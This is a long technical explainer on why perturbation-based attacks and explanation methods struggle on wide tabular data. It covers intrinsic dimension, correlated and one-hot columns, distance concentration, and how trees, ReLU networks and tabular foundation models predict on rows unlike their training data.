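# Why perturbation-based attacks struggle on high-dimensional tabular data

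## Perturbing table rows: who does it and what they need from it

Perturbation-based attacks change a machine-learning model's input slightly and observe what happens to the prediction, in order to learn something from the model or to fool it. Auditors use the same procedure to find out why a model made a particular decision. Researchers first studied many of these attacks on images and then applied them to tabular data, such as loan applications, hospital records or network traffic logs, where each row is a record and each column (or feature) has its own meaning, type and range. When the rows have hundreds or thousands of columns, some attacks that use altered rows do badly and others do well, and much depends on what the altered row is for.

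### What a classifier takes in and gives back

A tabular classifier is a function from rows to classes. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) writes it as f : C₁ × … × Cₘ × ℝᵈ → Y, where C₁ to Cₘ are the permitted values of m categorical features, ℝᵈ holds d numerical features, and Y is the set of classes. For example, a lender's table might list each applicant's income, employment status, mortgage debt, credit-card debt and total debt. Employment status is a category with, say, three values, the other four features are numbers, and Y has two members, grant and refuse. The model returns a class for each row, and many services also return a probability for each class. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to steal such models, assumes a service that returns both. In a label-only attack, the attacker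 sees the class but no probabilities.

Most models compute with numbers, so categories have to be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding replaces a category that has k possible values with k columns, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Employment status becomes three columns, with (1, 0, 0) for an employed applicant, so the lender's five features become seven columns. An occupation or diagnosis code can have hundreds of possible values and add hundreds of columns, so a form of ordinary length can become a very wide table.

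A perturbation is a deliberate change to some of a record's feature values. The change may be random. For example, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) adds a small random amount to each numerical column and flips each 0/1 column with some fixed probability. An attacker may instead search for a specific change that has the desired effect. Either way, the result is a synthetic input, which means any row that somebody altered or made up rather than observed.

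Nearly everything that attackers learn from synthetic inputs concerns the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's predicted class changes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the boundary has an exact formula. The model multiplies each column by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The class changes where w·x + b = 0, and a row's distance from that flat surface is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. The probability is near one half for rows close to the boundary and approaches 0 or 1 as the distance grows. Measuring the distance therefore gives an attacker the same information as the confidence score, even if the service hides the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that this relation between distance and confidence also holds in deep neural networks, whose boundaries are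 curved.

### Where real rows lie

The ambient dimension of a table is its number of columns, which is seven for the lender after encoding. Total debt is the sum of the other two debts, and the employment columns admit only three patterns, so real applicants can differ freely only in income, the two debts and which of the three employment categories they belong to. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which real rows vary. *Metric Space Spread, Intrinsic Dimension and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) describes it as the number of parameters needed to explain the variation locally. Among applicants with the same employment status, the intrinsic dimension is three, because only income and the two debts vary independently.

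Nobody knows all the dependencies in a real table in advance, so statisticians estimate the number of dimensions from the data. One way is to count neighbours. If doubling the radius around a typical row takes in about four times as many other rows, the data behave locally like a two-dimensional surface; if it takes in about eight times as many, they behave like a three-dimensional solid. The particle-physics paper *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the scale and need not be a whole number.

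The data manifold is the small part of the space that real rows lie in or near. In geometry a manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension, but the word is used loosely for tables. The lender's applicants, for example, lie on three separate sheets, one for each employment status, with nothing in between. A row is on-manifold if it is near the region where real rows lie and off-manifold if it is far from it. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that such a region exists and has far fewer dimensions than the data has columns. According to *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024), researchers have rarely stated the hypothesis rigorously, and it has a local version, about one given dataset, and a global version, about real-world datasets in general. An argument about a particular table needs only the local version, but someone has to check it for that table. Evidence from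 other datasets is of limited help. For instance, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that shrinking the pictures in some image datasets lowers the ambient dimension faster than the intrinsic one, and counts this as limited support for the hypothesis.

The term "high-dimensional" is used very loosely for tables, and attacks on tabular data have been tested on anything from four features to more than six thousand columns. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried their attack on both Adult, a set of US census records with about 100 columns after encoding, and Texas-100, a set of hospital records with 6,170. An attacker who flips each 0/1 column with a probability of 1% changes one value on average across 100 such columns, and about 62 across 6,170. At the smaller end, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular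 Data Driven Models*, had to cut a network-traffic dataset to four features to make their tests computationally feasible. Magara and colleagues caution that their findings on model stealing may not extend to high-dimensional targets.

### Why a table is not an image

High dimensionality alone cannot explain why these attacks struggle on tables, because images have many dimensions too. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. People can still recognise what it shows after a little noise is added to every number, although the noisy picture may be unlike anything a camera produces. Every pixel value is an intensity on the same fixed scale, usually 0 to 255, and small changes in intensity preserve the visible pattern.

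This lets image researchers use a simple definition of an attack. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers, defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example if ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. Here f is the model, x the original input, y its true class, ε a small limit, and ‖·‖ₚ one of several standard measures of length. The definition assumes that no change within the limit alters the true class, so if the prediction changes there, the model has made a mistake.

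That assumption fails for rows because their values, according to Silva and colleagues, "lack perceptual structure". Distance in the encoded table is therefore a poor guide to meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider an applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature has changed, but the lender now faces a different risk and may be right to refuse. Conversely, a payment of 101 euros instead of 100 means much the same to everybody, but the change could still let a fraud evade a detector.

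One-hot columns distort the measure further. Switching categories changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which always moves the row a Euclidean distance of √2, while a numerical column can move by as little as the attacker likes. He and colleagues observe that an attack with a limit on total distance must therefore either leave the categories nearly unchanged or use a limit so loose that the perturbations become disproportionately large.

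A row with a little noise in every column may not describe a possible person. If an applicant has 0.93 in the employed column, 0.11 in the self-employed column and a total debt that no longer equals the sum of its parts, no one could have submitted that application, so the model's decision on it can't be right or wrong. Attacks built for images do not prevent this. Silva and colleagues ran one unmodified and found values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1.

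### Four uses of an altered row

Whether it matters that a perturbed row describes nobody depends on how the row is used. The four main uses are membership inference, model extraction, evasion and auditing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the first three in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Auditing is not an attack. Only evasion requires a realistic row for its own sake. The other uses require an informative answer from the model, and realism matters only as far as it affects that answer.

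Membership inference is an attack in which someone who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in a model's training set. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model that links cancer patients' body measurements to their reaction to a drug, so anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has cancer. Their attack assumes that training rows tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than other rows. The attacker submits many noisy copies of the record to the model and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. The copies need to reveal how stable the label is, but they don't have to look like real patients. If the noise is too small for the model, no labels change, for members or non-members, and if it is too large, the labels no longer reflect the neighbourhood of the original record. Choquette-Choo and colleagues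 choose the amount using a shadow model, a stand-in that the attacker trains on similar data and whose training rows the attacker therefore knows.

Model extraction is an attack that trains a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The copy may be valuable in itself, and NIST notes that it is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's workings can attack it more powerfully. Success has its own measure, fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original model give the same class. Magara and colleagues write it as an expectation over real data:

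Sim(f̂, f) = E[1(f̂(x) = f(x))], with x drawn from P.

Here f̂ is the copy, 1(·) equals 1 when the two models agree and 0 otherwise, and P is the distribution of real rows. Fidelity is different from accuracy. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations, that an accurate copy can still disagree often with the original, since the two may err on different rows. High fidelity also does not determine a single copy. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) finds that equally faithful copies of a tabular model can disagree with each other about individual people.

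The attacker can send rows from the same source as the training data, rows from a related source, or invented rows, which are roughly the categories used in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). Invented rows usually improve the copy most when they lie near the decision boundary. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and grants the loan at 60,000, with every other column unchanged. If there is a single threshold in between, a query at 45,000 halves the interval that contains it, and fifteen queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, narrow it to less than one euro. A query at 200,000 would add almost no information. The service may well answer queries about applicants who don't exist, though Magara and colleagues mention a defence that looks for abnormal patterns of queries. The larger difficulty is that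 fidelity counts agreement on real rows, so knowing the boundary precisely in a region that no applicant occupies does not help the attacker.

An evasion attack alters a record so that a deployed model misclassifies it. The altered row has to pass as a real record because it will be used as one. A fraudulent payment, for example, must still go through. Dyrmishi and colleagues list what this involves. The attacker cannot change some features, such as date of birth or blood group. Other features have a type and a range, so an age may have to be a whole number from 0 to 120. Others depend on each other, as the three debts do. These rules are called constraints, and a row that satisfies all of them may still look odd to a human reviewer, for instance if the income does not fit the declared expenses. The true class must also stay the same, so an applicant who gets a loan by actually earning more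 has not carried out an evasion attack. On images, a perturbation counts as small if people cannot see it. *CaFA* (2025), an attack system for tables, instead tries to minimize the attacker's effort, which earlier work had expressed in money.

Auditors alter rows to learn what a model relies on when it decides about real applicants. They usually produce a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its influence on one prediction. LIME, a widely used method, generates variations on a row, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, which is based on game theory, credits each feature with its average marginal contribution to the prediction. Common versions estimate this by replacing some of the row's values with values from other rows. If the altered rows are unlike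 any the model receives in use, the attribution may describe behaviour that no real applicant triggers. The problem also matters for attacks that use explanations. Oksuz and colleagues count 25 studies that exploit them to copy models, infer membership or reconstruct private records.

Auditors are also the least likely to notice that something has gone wrong, because there is usually no correct attribution to compare theirs with. An evader finds out whether the payment went through, a model thief can measure the copy's fidelity on held-out rows, and a membership attacker can test the attack on a shadow model.

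## Why changes to rows with many columns produce unrealistic rows

Changes that would be harmless alone can make a row unrealistic when made to every column. How unrealistic the row becomes depends on how many values change, whether the row moves in a direction in which real rows vary, whether correlated columns change together, and whether encoded categories remain valid.

### Small changes add up

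Suppose an attacker flips each 0/1 column of a row independently with probability q. A row with d such columns gets dq flips on average, with a standard deviation of √(dq(1 − q)). For 600 columns and q = 0.05, the attacker changes 30 values on average, with a standard deviation of about five, and the chance of changing none is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 trillion. The hospital records in Texas-100 have 6,170 columns, so the same q changes about 309 values per row on average.

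Noise in numerical columns accumulates too. If the attacker adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of d columns, the squared length of the change averages ds², so the length is close to s√d. With s = 0.1, a row moves about 0.24 in a table of six columns, 2.4 in one of 600 and 7.9 in one of 6,170. An attacker staying within a fixed distance of the original row has to use less noise per column as the table gets wider.

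Whether many changes make a row unrealistic depends on the table. *What is the dimension of your binary data?* (Tatti, Mielikäinen and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2006) analyses 88,162 shopping baskets from a Belgian supermarket. The table has 16,470 columns, and the average basket contains about 10 items. Flipping each column with probability 0.05 would, on average, remove half an item from such a basket and add about 823. But if a table had 600 columns that each recorded an independent toss of a fair coin, flipping 30 of a row's values would leave it exactly as realistic as before, because all sequences of fair tosses are equally likely.

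### Most directions lead away from the data

Isotropic noise has the same variance, s², in every direction. Suppose the real rows of a numerical table with 600 columns lie on a flat 20-dimensional surface. The space then has 20 perpendicular directions along the surface and 580 pointing away from it. The squared length of the noise averages 20s² along the surface and 580s² away from it, so about 97% of the average squared length (580/600) is off the surface.

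With s = 0.1, the row moves about 0.45 along the surface and 2.4 away from it. Reducing the noise shrinks both distances by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A curved surface gives nearly the same result if the noise is small enough that the surface is nearly flat over that distance. In general, if rows vary in k of d directions, the off-manifold share is 1 − k/d, so it depends on the ratio of intrinsic dimension (k) to ambient dimension (d), not on the number of columns alone.

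### Correlated columns have to move together

In real tables, rows usually vary a lot in some directions and only a little, rather than not at all, in others. Suppose the lender's columns for mortgage debt and total debt are standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.95. An attacker could raise both values by 0.5, or raise one by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5. Both changes have the same ordinary length, about 0.71.

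The Mahalanobis distance measures a change relative to how much real rows vary in that direction. Its square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the change and Σ the table of variances and covariances. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The change (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.025/0.0975, or about 0.26, while (0.5, −0.5) gives 0.975/0.0975 = 10. The second result is much larger because the difference between the two debts hardly varies among real applicants. Its standard deviation is only 0.32, so moving the debts in opposite directions, which changes the difference by 1, shifts it by more than three standard deviations. Moving them together also changes their sum by 1, but the sum has a standard deviation of nearly 2. Independent noise moves the two debts in opposite directions as often as together.

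Other dependences hold only for some rows. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of loan applications, where a high credit score goes with approval almost regardless of the other columns, but with a low score the outcome depends on income and debt. The Mahalanobis distance can miss such relationships because it uses one correlation per pair of columns for the whole table.

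### Encoded categories break

Independent flips can also break one-hot blocks, each of which must contain exactly one 1. If a category has ten possible values and each of its ten columns flips with probability 0.05, nothing flips with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, and the block stays valid. It also stays valid if the 1 becomes 0 and exactly one of the nine zeros becomes 1, which has probability 0.05 × 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.015. The block therefore stays valid about 61% of the time. A row with ten such blocks stays valid with probability 0.614¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

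Discarding the invalid rows and trying again would take an attacker about 130 attempts per valid row, and about 78% of the valid rows would have the same ten categories as the original.

The better method treats the category as one feature and occasionally replaces its value with another permitted one. This keeps every block valid, but the new value may not fit the rest of the row.

### Column count and dependence

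Wide tables often have strongly dependent columns, but a calculation can separate the effect of width from the effect of dependence. If the rows follow a Gaussian distribution with d standardised columns and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a real row from the average row has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to each column raises that squared distance by an average of s² times the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹.

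The table below gives the rise for s = 0.1, first with independent columns and then with columns whose correlation is 0.95 between neighbours, 0.95² between columns two apart, and so on. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) uses the same correlation pattern in a simulation.

| Columns | Squared distance of real rows (mean ± standard deviation) | Average rise, independent columns | Average rise, correlated columns |
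|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 ± 10 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 600 | 600 ± 35 | 6 | 117 |

With independent columns, the noise is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between rows, even at 600 columns. The average rise would equal one standard deviation only at about 20,000 columns. With correlated columns, it does so at about 50, and at 600 the noisy row stands out by more than three standard deviations. Under these assumptions, the noise makes a row unrealistic mainly because the columns are correlated, and additional columns make the effect easier to detect.

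Kim and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation. They kept the number of columns at 10 or 50 and estimated the intrinsic dimension with two standard methods. Both estimates fell as they raised the correlation.

Sparse binary tables are an exception. Random flips make the supermarket baskets unrealistic even if no product's sales depend on any other's, because the flip rate is the same for every value, however rare. A flip rate of 5% is about 80 times the share of 1s in the table.

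### Why staying close to real rows helps less in many dimensions

An attacker can't easily avoid unrealistic rows by keeping only the altered rows that lie close to a real one, because few real rows in a wide table are close to anything. If a table has ten independent columns with values spread evenly over their ranges, a cube-shaped neighbourhood that contains 1% of the rows has to cover 63% of each column's range. With 100 columns, it has to cover 95%.

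Distances also become less informative. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about the distance D from a query point to a randomly drawn row. For a fixed number of rows, if the variance of Dᵖ/E[Dᵖ] shrinks to zero as columns are added, for some fixed power p, then for every ε > 0 the probability that

(distance to the farthest row) ≤ (1 + ε) × (distance to the nearest row)

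approaches 1. Independent columns with the same distribution show why. The squared distance is a sum of one contribution per column, so its mean grows in proportion to the number of columns m and its standard deviation only in proportion to √m. The relative spread falls as 1/√m, and the distances bunch together. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call this distance concentration.

The effect is already strong with 20 columns. Beyer and colleagues simulated tables of a million rows with independent, uniformly distributed columns and averaged the results over 1,000 query points. With one column, the farthest row was on the order of ten million times as far from the query point as the nearest. With ten columns, that ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and with 20 columns it was four.

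A distance limit is therefore a lenient test of realism. In a table with 600 independent standardised columns, two real rows are typically about 35 apart, and the closest of a million rows to a given row is likely to be about 30 away. A noisy copy with s = 0.1 is only 2.4 from its original. The correlated rows in the table above are on average just as far apart as the independent ones, and noise that moves them only 2.4 makes them stand out by three standard deviations. Any limit loose enough to count a typical pair of real rows as neighbours would also accept the noisy copies.

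The attacker could instead try to learn which combinations of values occur. Thirty binary columns allow more than a billion combinations, and 600 allow 2⁶⁰⁰, a 181-digit number. Beyer and colleagues point out that if the rows are random combinations of m binary values, nearest-neighbour queries become reliable only when the number of rows approaches 2ᵐ. Estimating how often each pair of columns is 1 together is far easier, since 600 columns form only 179,700 pairs, but these frequencies do not determine which larger combinations occur.

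None of this applies if the additional columns add little new variation. Beyer and colleagues also generated rows with up to 100 columns that lay on a two-dimensional plane. The contrast between near and far rows stayed about as high as in a table with one or two columns. Durrant and Kabán later proved the converse of the 1999 theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* and applied it to linear latent-variable models, in which hidden variables drive the observed columns.

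Correlation alone does not preserve the contrast between distances, though. In another simulation by Beyer and colleagues, each column was half the previous column plus a new random amount, so every column was correlated with every other. Distances still concentrated almost exactly as they did with independent columns, because the random amounts gave each new column variation of its own. On the plane, by contrast, two random numbers determined all 100 columns.

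Clusters can also preserve contrast. If real rows form tight groups and the altered row lands inside one, that group is clearly nearer than the others. If the row lands between groups, Beyer and colleagues' theorem also applies to the choice of the nearest group. Contrast in real data can fall between these two extremes. Beyer and colleagues tested about 13,500 images, each reduced to 64 columns of colour information. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one.

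Some evidence also suggests that statistical models can recognise unusual rows in tables of moderate width. Kim and colleagues trained normalizing flows, neural networks that estimate how probable a row is, on 47 tables from an anomaly detection benchmark. On average, the models rated a normal row as more probable than an anomalous one in about 86% of comparisons, and the figure was below half for only one table. The anomalies came from the benchmark, not from an attacker's perturbations, and most of the tables have fewer than 100 features. Still, the result shows that a model can learn something useful about the joint distribution without seeing every combination of values.

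### How many dimensions real tables have

The argument about directions applies less to a table whose intrinsic dimension is close to its number of columns. Kim and colleagues compared four standard image datasets with four tables. The intrinsic dimension was at most 2% of the number of pixel values for the images, but between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for the tables. By the formula 1 − k/d, isotropic noise would have 19% to 61% of its squared length off the manifold on those tables, compared with at least 98% on the images.

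Those tables have at most a few dozen columns, and others are more constrained. Kim and colleagues also report the ratio for 28 tables on which their detector did not rank first or second. The intrinsic dimension was below a tenth of the column count in five of them and below four tenths in 21. The true ratios may be higher, because the usual estimators underestimate large intrinsic dimensions.

The number of columns in a table is a weak predictor of its intrinsic dimension. *Scikit-dimension* (2021) introduced a software package with 19 estimation methods and applied them to a large collection of public tables. The average of the 19 estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of columns, so column count accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that average. Tables with similar numbers of rows and columns could have quite different intrinsic dimensions.

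The methods also give conflicting estimates. Duplicating every column of a table raised some of the estimates considerably, even though it adds no new information. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that the well-known DANCo method often returned values close to the ambient dimension for three real datasets that researchers widely believe to have a low intrinsic dimension.

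There is less evidence about tables with thousands of columns. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) tested estimators on datasets with 3 to 96 columns. *intRinsic* (2021), which describes another software package, estimates a dimension of about 10, with a range of about 8 to 13, for the Alon dataset, a table of gene activity with far more columns than rows. But the table has only 62 rows, and any 62 rows fit on a flat surface of at most 61 dimensions, so the low estimate is weak evidence about where a new patient's row could lie.

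### When the values are zeros and ones

The idea of a manifold fits binary tables badly. Every row of zeros and ones is a corner of a cube, and the corners are isolated points. Beyer and colleagues observe that the set of all corners has a fractal dimension of 0, even though random corners are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbour search. A row has no surface to move along, so the 97% calculation does not apply to bit flips.

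Tatti and colleagues estimate a table's effective dimension by counting neighbours at growing distances and fitting a slope to the counts on logarithmic scales. The distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ. Because the slopes are tiny, they convert each one into the number of independent columns that would produce it. Kosarak, a record of clicks on a Hungarian news site with 41,271 columns, has a slope of 0.96, which converts to 2,378 independent columns. Across eight real tables, the converted figure ranges from 6% to 47% of the actual number of columns.

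To isolate the effect of dependence between columns, they compared each table with an artificial one that had the same number of columns and the same share of 1s in each column, but whose columns were independent. The artificial table had the larger slope in all eight cases. For a table of courses taken by computer-science students, the slope was 5.94 for the artificial version and 1.56 for the real one. Real binary rows therefore vary much less freely than the number of columns suggests, which is the part of the manifold idea that matters for perturbations.

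However, the number that Tatti and colleagues calculate is not the dimension of a surface, because a piece of a surface cannot have more dimensions than the whole. Their number is 15 for Paleo, a table of fossil finds with 139 columns, but 37, 50 and 46 for the three clusters they split it into. Principal component analysis, which counts the straight directions needed to account for a given share of the variance, ranked the tables differently. At 90% of the variance, it gave 79 directions for Paleo and 81 for Accidents, a table of Belgian traffic accidents, while Tatti and colleagues' measure gave 15 and 220.

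In *What is the intrinsic dimension of your binary data?*, Hanika and Hille (2024) returned to the same question but did not use distances, because they consider it debatable whether the number of differing columns means anything for such data. Their measure uses groups of rows that share a set of 1s. It gives about 240 for Mushroom, which has 117 columns, and between 644 million and 888 million for WebView-2, a record of visits to a shopping site with 3,340 columns. These values exceed the number of columns, so they cannot be counts of directions in the table. For binary rows, "off-manifold" can only mean that the source of the data would hardly ever produce that combination of values.

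Mixed tables have a separate sheet for each combination of categories. The lender's table has only three sheets, but a table with ten categorical columns of ten values each has ten billion possible sheets. Even with a million rows, at least 99.99% of those sheets are empty, so changing a category will often move a row to a sheet with no observed rows.

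## What models predict on rows unlike their training data

Suppose every training row has x₁ = x₂ and the value to predict equals both. The functions x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ all fit these rows perfectly. At (1.5, 0.5), a row that breaks the rule, they return 1.5, 0.5 and 5.5. A lender that refused applicants with a score above 1 would refuse this applicant if it used the first or third function, but not if it used the second.

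More training rows of the same kind would not determine what a model predicts at (1.5, 0.5). Any function of the form ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits those rows, and at this point it returns 0.5 + a, which can be any number. Nobody can check the prediction either, because a row that describes no real person has no correct answer. Accordingly, Chen and Liu's *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* assigns a true label only to natural data.

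The prediction on rows unlike the training data depends on how the model was fitted. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The two columns are identical in the training data, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Starting from 0.3 and −0.1, the weights end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the prediction at (1.5, 0.5) is 1.2. Starting from zero, they end at 0.5 each, and the prediction is 1. A small penalty on the squared weights also gives equal weights. A penalty on their absolute values rules out 5x₁ − 4x₂, but x₁, x₂ and every weighted average of the two have the same penalty.

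Such choices don't affect predictions on real rows, but they change how much noise alters the model's output. If an attacker adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both columns, the resulting noise in the output has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 0.64 for 5x₁ − 4x₂. The second model appears nine times as sensitive, although both give the same output on every row that can occur.

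Few real columns are exactly equal. The lender's two debts have a correlation of 0.95, and the variance of their sum is 39 times that of their difference. The training rows therefore contain only a little information about how the difference affects the outcome. In a linear regression, the standard error of the weight on the difference would be about six times that of the weight on the sum.

### Trees and boosted trees

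A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold. This divides the space into boxes, and the tree returns a single value for each box. When x₁ = x₂ in all training rows, a split on x₁ is as good as the same split on x₂, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Suppose the tree first separates rows with x₁ > 1 and then divides the rest at x₂ = 0.5. The box with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ > 0.5 takes its value from training rows where both columns are between 0.5 and 1, but it also contains (0, 50). Regions with no training rows therefore get their predictions from training rows elsewhere in the same box.

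Predictions are also constant beyond the outermost thresholds. If a lender's tree has no income threshold above 90,000 euros, an applicant who earns 100,000 and one who earns 10 million get the same prediction if their other features are the same.

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects numerical predictions. They turned school mathematics problems into programs and used each program to fill a table, so every possible row has a correct answer. In the main test, they drew 128 rows from each of 100 tables, trained on the 102 rows with the smallest answers and tested on the other 26. Four kinds of tree ensemble, which combine many trees, got at most 0.2% of the test answers exactly right. In 82% of test rows, every main input lay within its training range but the answer did not.

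Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to tree ensembles being unable to return a value above the largest training answer. That is true of random forests, which average their trees, but boosted trees can exceed it because they add their outputs together. For example, if the training rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have answers 0, 1 and 1, boosted trees with one split each can fit them exactly only by adding 1 for each column that contains a 1, so they return 2 at (1, 1). A boosted classifier converts the sum into a probability, so a row with a combination of features that no real row has can get a more confident prediction than any training row.

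### Neural networks far from the data

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), in each of their units. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that if a row x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the row αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each class score is a linear function of α, so the gaps between the scores also grow linearly. Scores are usually converted into probabilities with an exponential function, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

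The theorem holds for almost every starting row if no two classes have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider that condition very weak. They also point out that dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help, because the gaps between scores still grow without limit.

Networks built from radial basis functions (RBFs) do the opposite. Each unit's response depends on the distance from one training row and fades to zero as that distance grows. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives every class nearly the same probability far from all training rows.

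A third type uses tanh in place of ReLU. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1. Far from the training data, nearly every unit is close to one of these limits, so the score stops changing and the confidence stays where it is, which may be high.

The table below compares four toy classifiers that each take a single input, x. All four are equally confident at x = 1, which represents the outermost training row.

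| Toy classifier | Score | Confidence at x = 1 | at x = 3 | at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 2x for x > 0 | 0.88 | 0.998 | above 0.9999999 |
| tanh network | 2.63 tanh(x) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Decision tree | 2 for x > 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RBF network | 2 exp(−(x − 1)²) | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The ReLU theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, although Hein and colleagues' experiments were all on images. One-hot columns also have a fixed range, but income and debt can grow unless the service checks their ranges. However, the theorem covers only rows far from the data, and an attacker who adds a little noise to every column stays close to the original row.

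Researchers have also changed the networks. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose probability dominates those of the original classes far from the training data.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN and similar models do not need fitting to each new table. The user gives a pretrained network the whole labelled training table, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the network returns predictions. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the first TabPFN was pretrained on millions of artificial datasets so that its predictions approximate Bayesian inference. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists soft limits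 of 100 columns for the first version of TabPFN, 500 for the second and 2,000 for version 2.5. The Texas-100 hospital records have 6,170 columns, which exceeds all three limits.

On Cheng and colleagues' test, TabPFN v2.5 predicted better than the trees but did not recover the rule. Its predictions followed the trend beyond the range of the training answers, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average test answer. Only 7.8% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 39.5% when the test rows were a random sample. Increasing the sample from 128 rows to 2,048 raised the 7.8% by 0.4 percentage points. The small samples usually contained enough information to find the rule, since a program that searches for short formulas solved 72 of the 100 tables completely from the same rows. It succeeded because formulas were the right kind of function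 for this data.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFN v2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the training rows. In one late layer, it weights each training row by its similarity to the new row, and the weighted labels correlate closely with the final probabilities (0.89 on average over 49 datasets). Making all the weights equal reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, the level of always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model, behaves as if it averaged its internal representations of the training rows in each class and chose the class whose average was nearest to the new row.

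Neither the weighted vote nor the nearest-class-average rule has an obvious way to abstain. The vote's weights add up to one however unusual the new row is, and some class average is always the nearest. A row unlike anything in the context could therefore still get a confident prediction. This is an inference from how the procedures work, since Biloš and colleagues' attacks altered the training table rather than the row to be classified.

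Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, start from a simplified model that makes the opposite prediction:

p(y | x) = (απ_y + Σᵢ β(‖x − xᵢ‖) · 1[yᵢ = y]) / (α + Σᵢ β(‖x − xᵢ‖)).

Here π_y is the probability of class y before any data, α > 0 is the weight given to π_y, and β is a similarity that falls to zero with distance. Far from every training row xᵢ, the sums go to zero and the α term dominates, so the prediction returns to π_y. With two equally likely classes, the confidence would fall to 50%. A vote whose weights always add up to one has no α term to return it to π_y.

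### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar rows?

Wu and colleagues tested this on 14 tables with at most 500 columns. They removed one class from each training table and classified rows from both the remaining classes and the removed one. All test rows came from people, courses, time periods or other groups absent from the training table. If low confidence were a good sign of unfamiliarity, a row from the removed class would nearly always get a less confident prediction than a row from a remaining class.

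With TabPFN v2, predictions were less confident for rows from a class missing from the training data in only 56.6% of comparisons on average, where chance is 50%. On four tables, the figure was between 13% and 24%, so rows from the missing class usually got more confident predictions. Distance to the nearest training rows did better, at 74.2%. Wu and colleagues' method, which combines confidence with three distances and calibrates them on groups held out from the training table, reached 81.8%.

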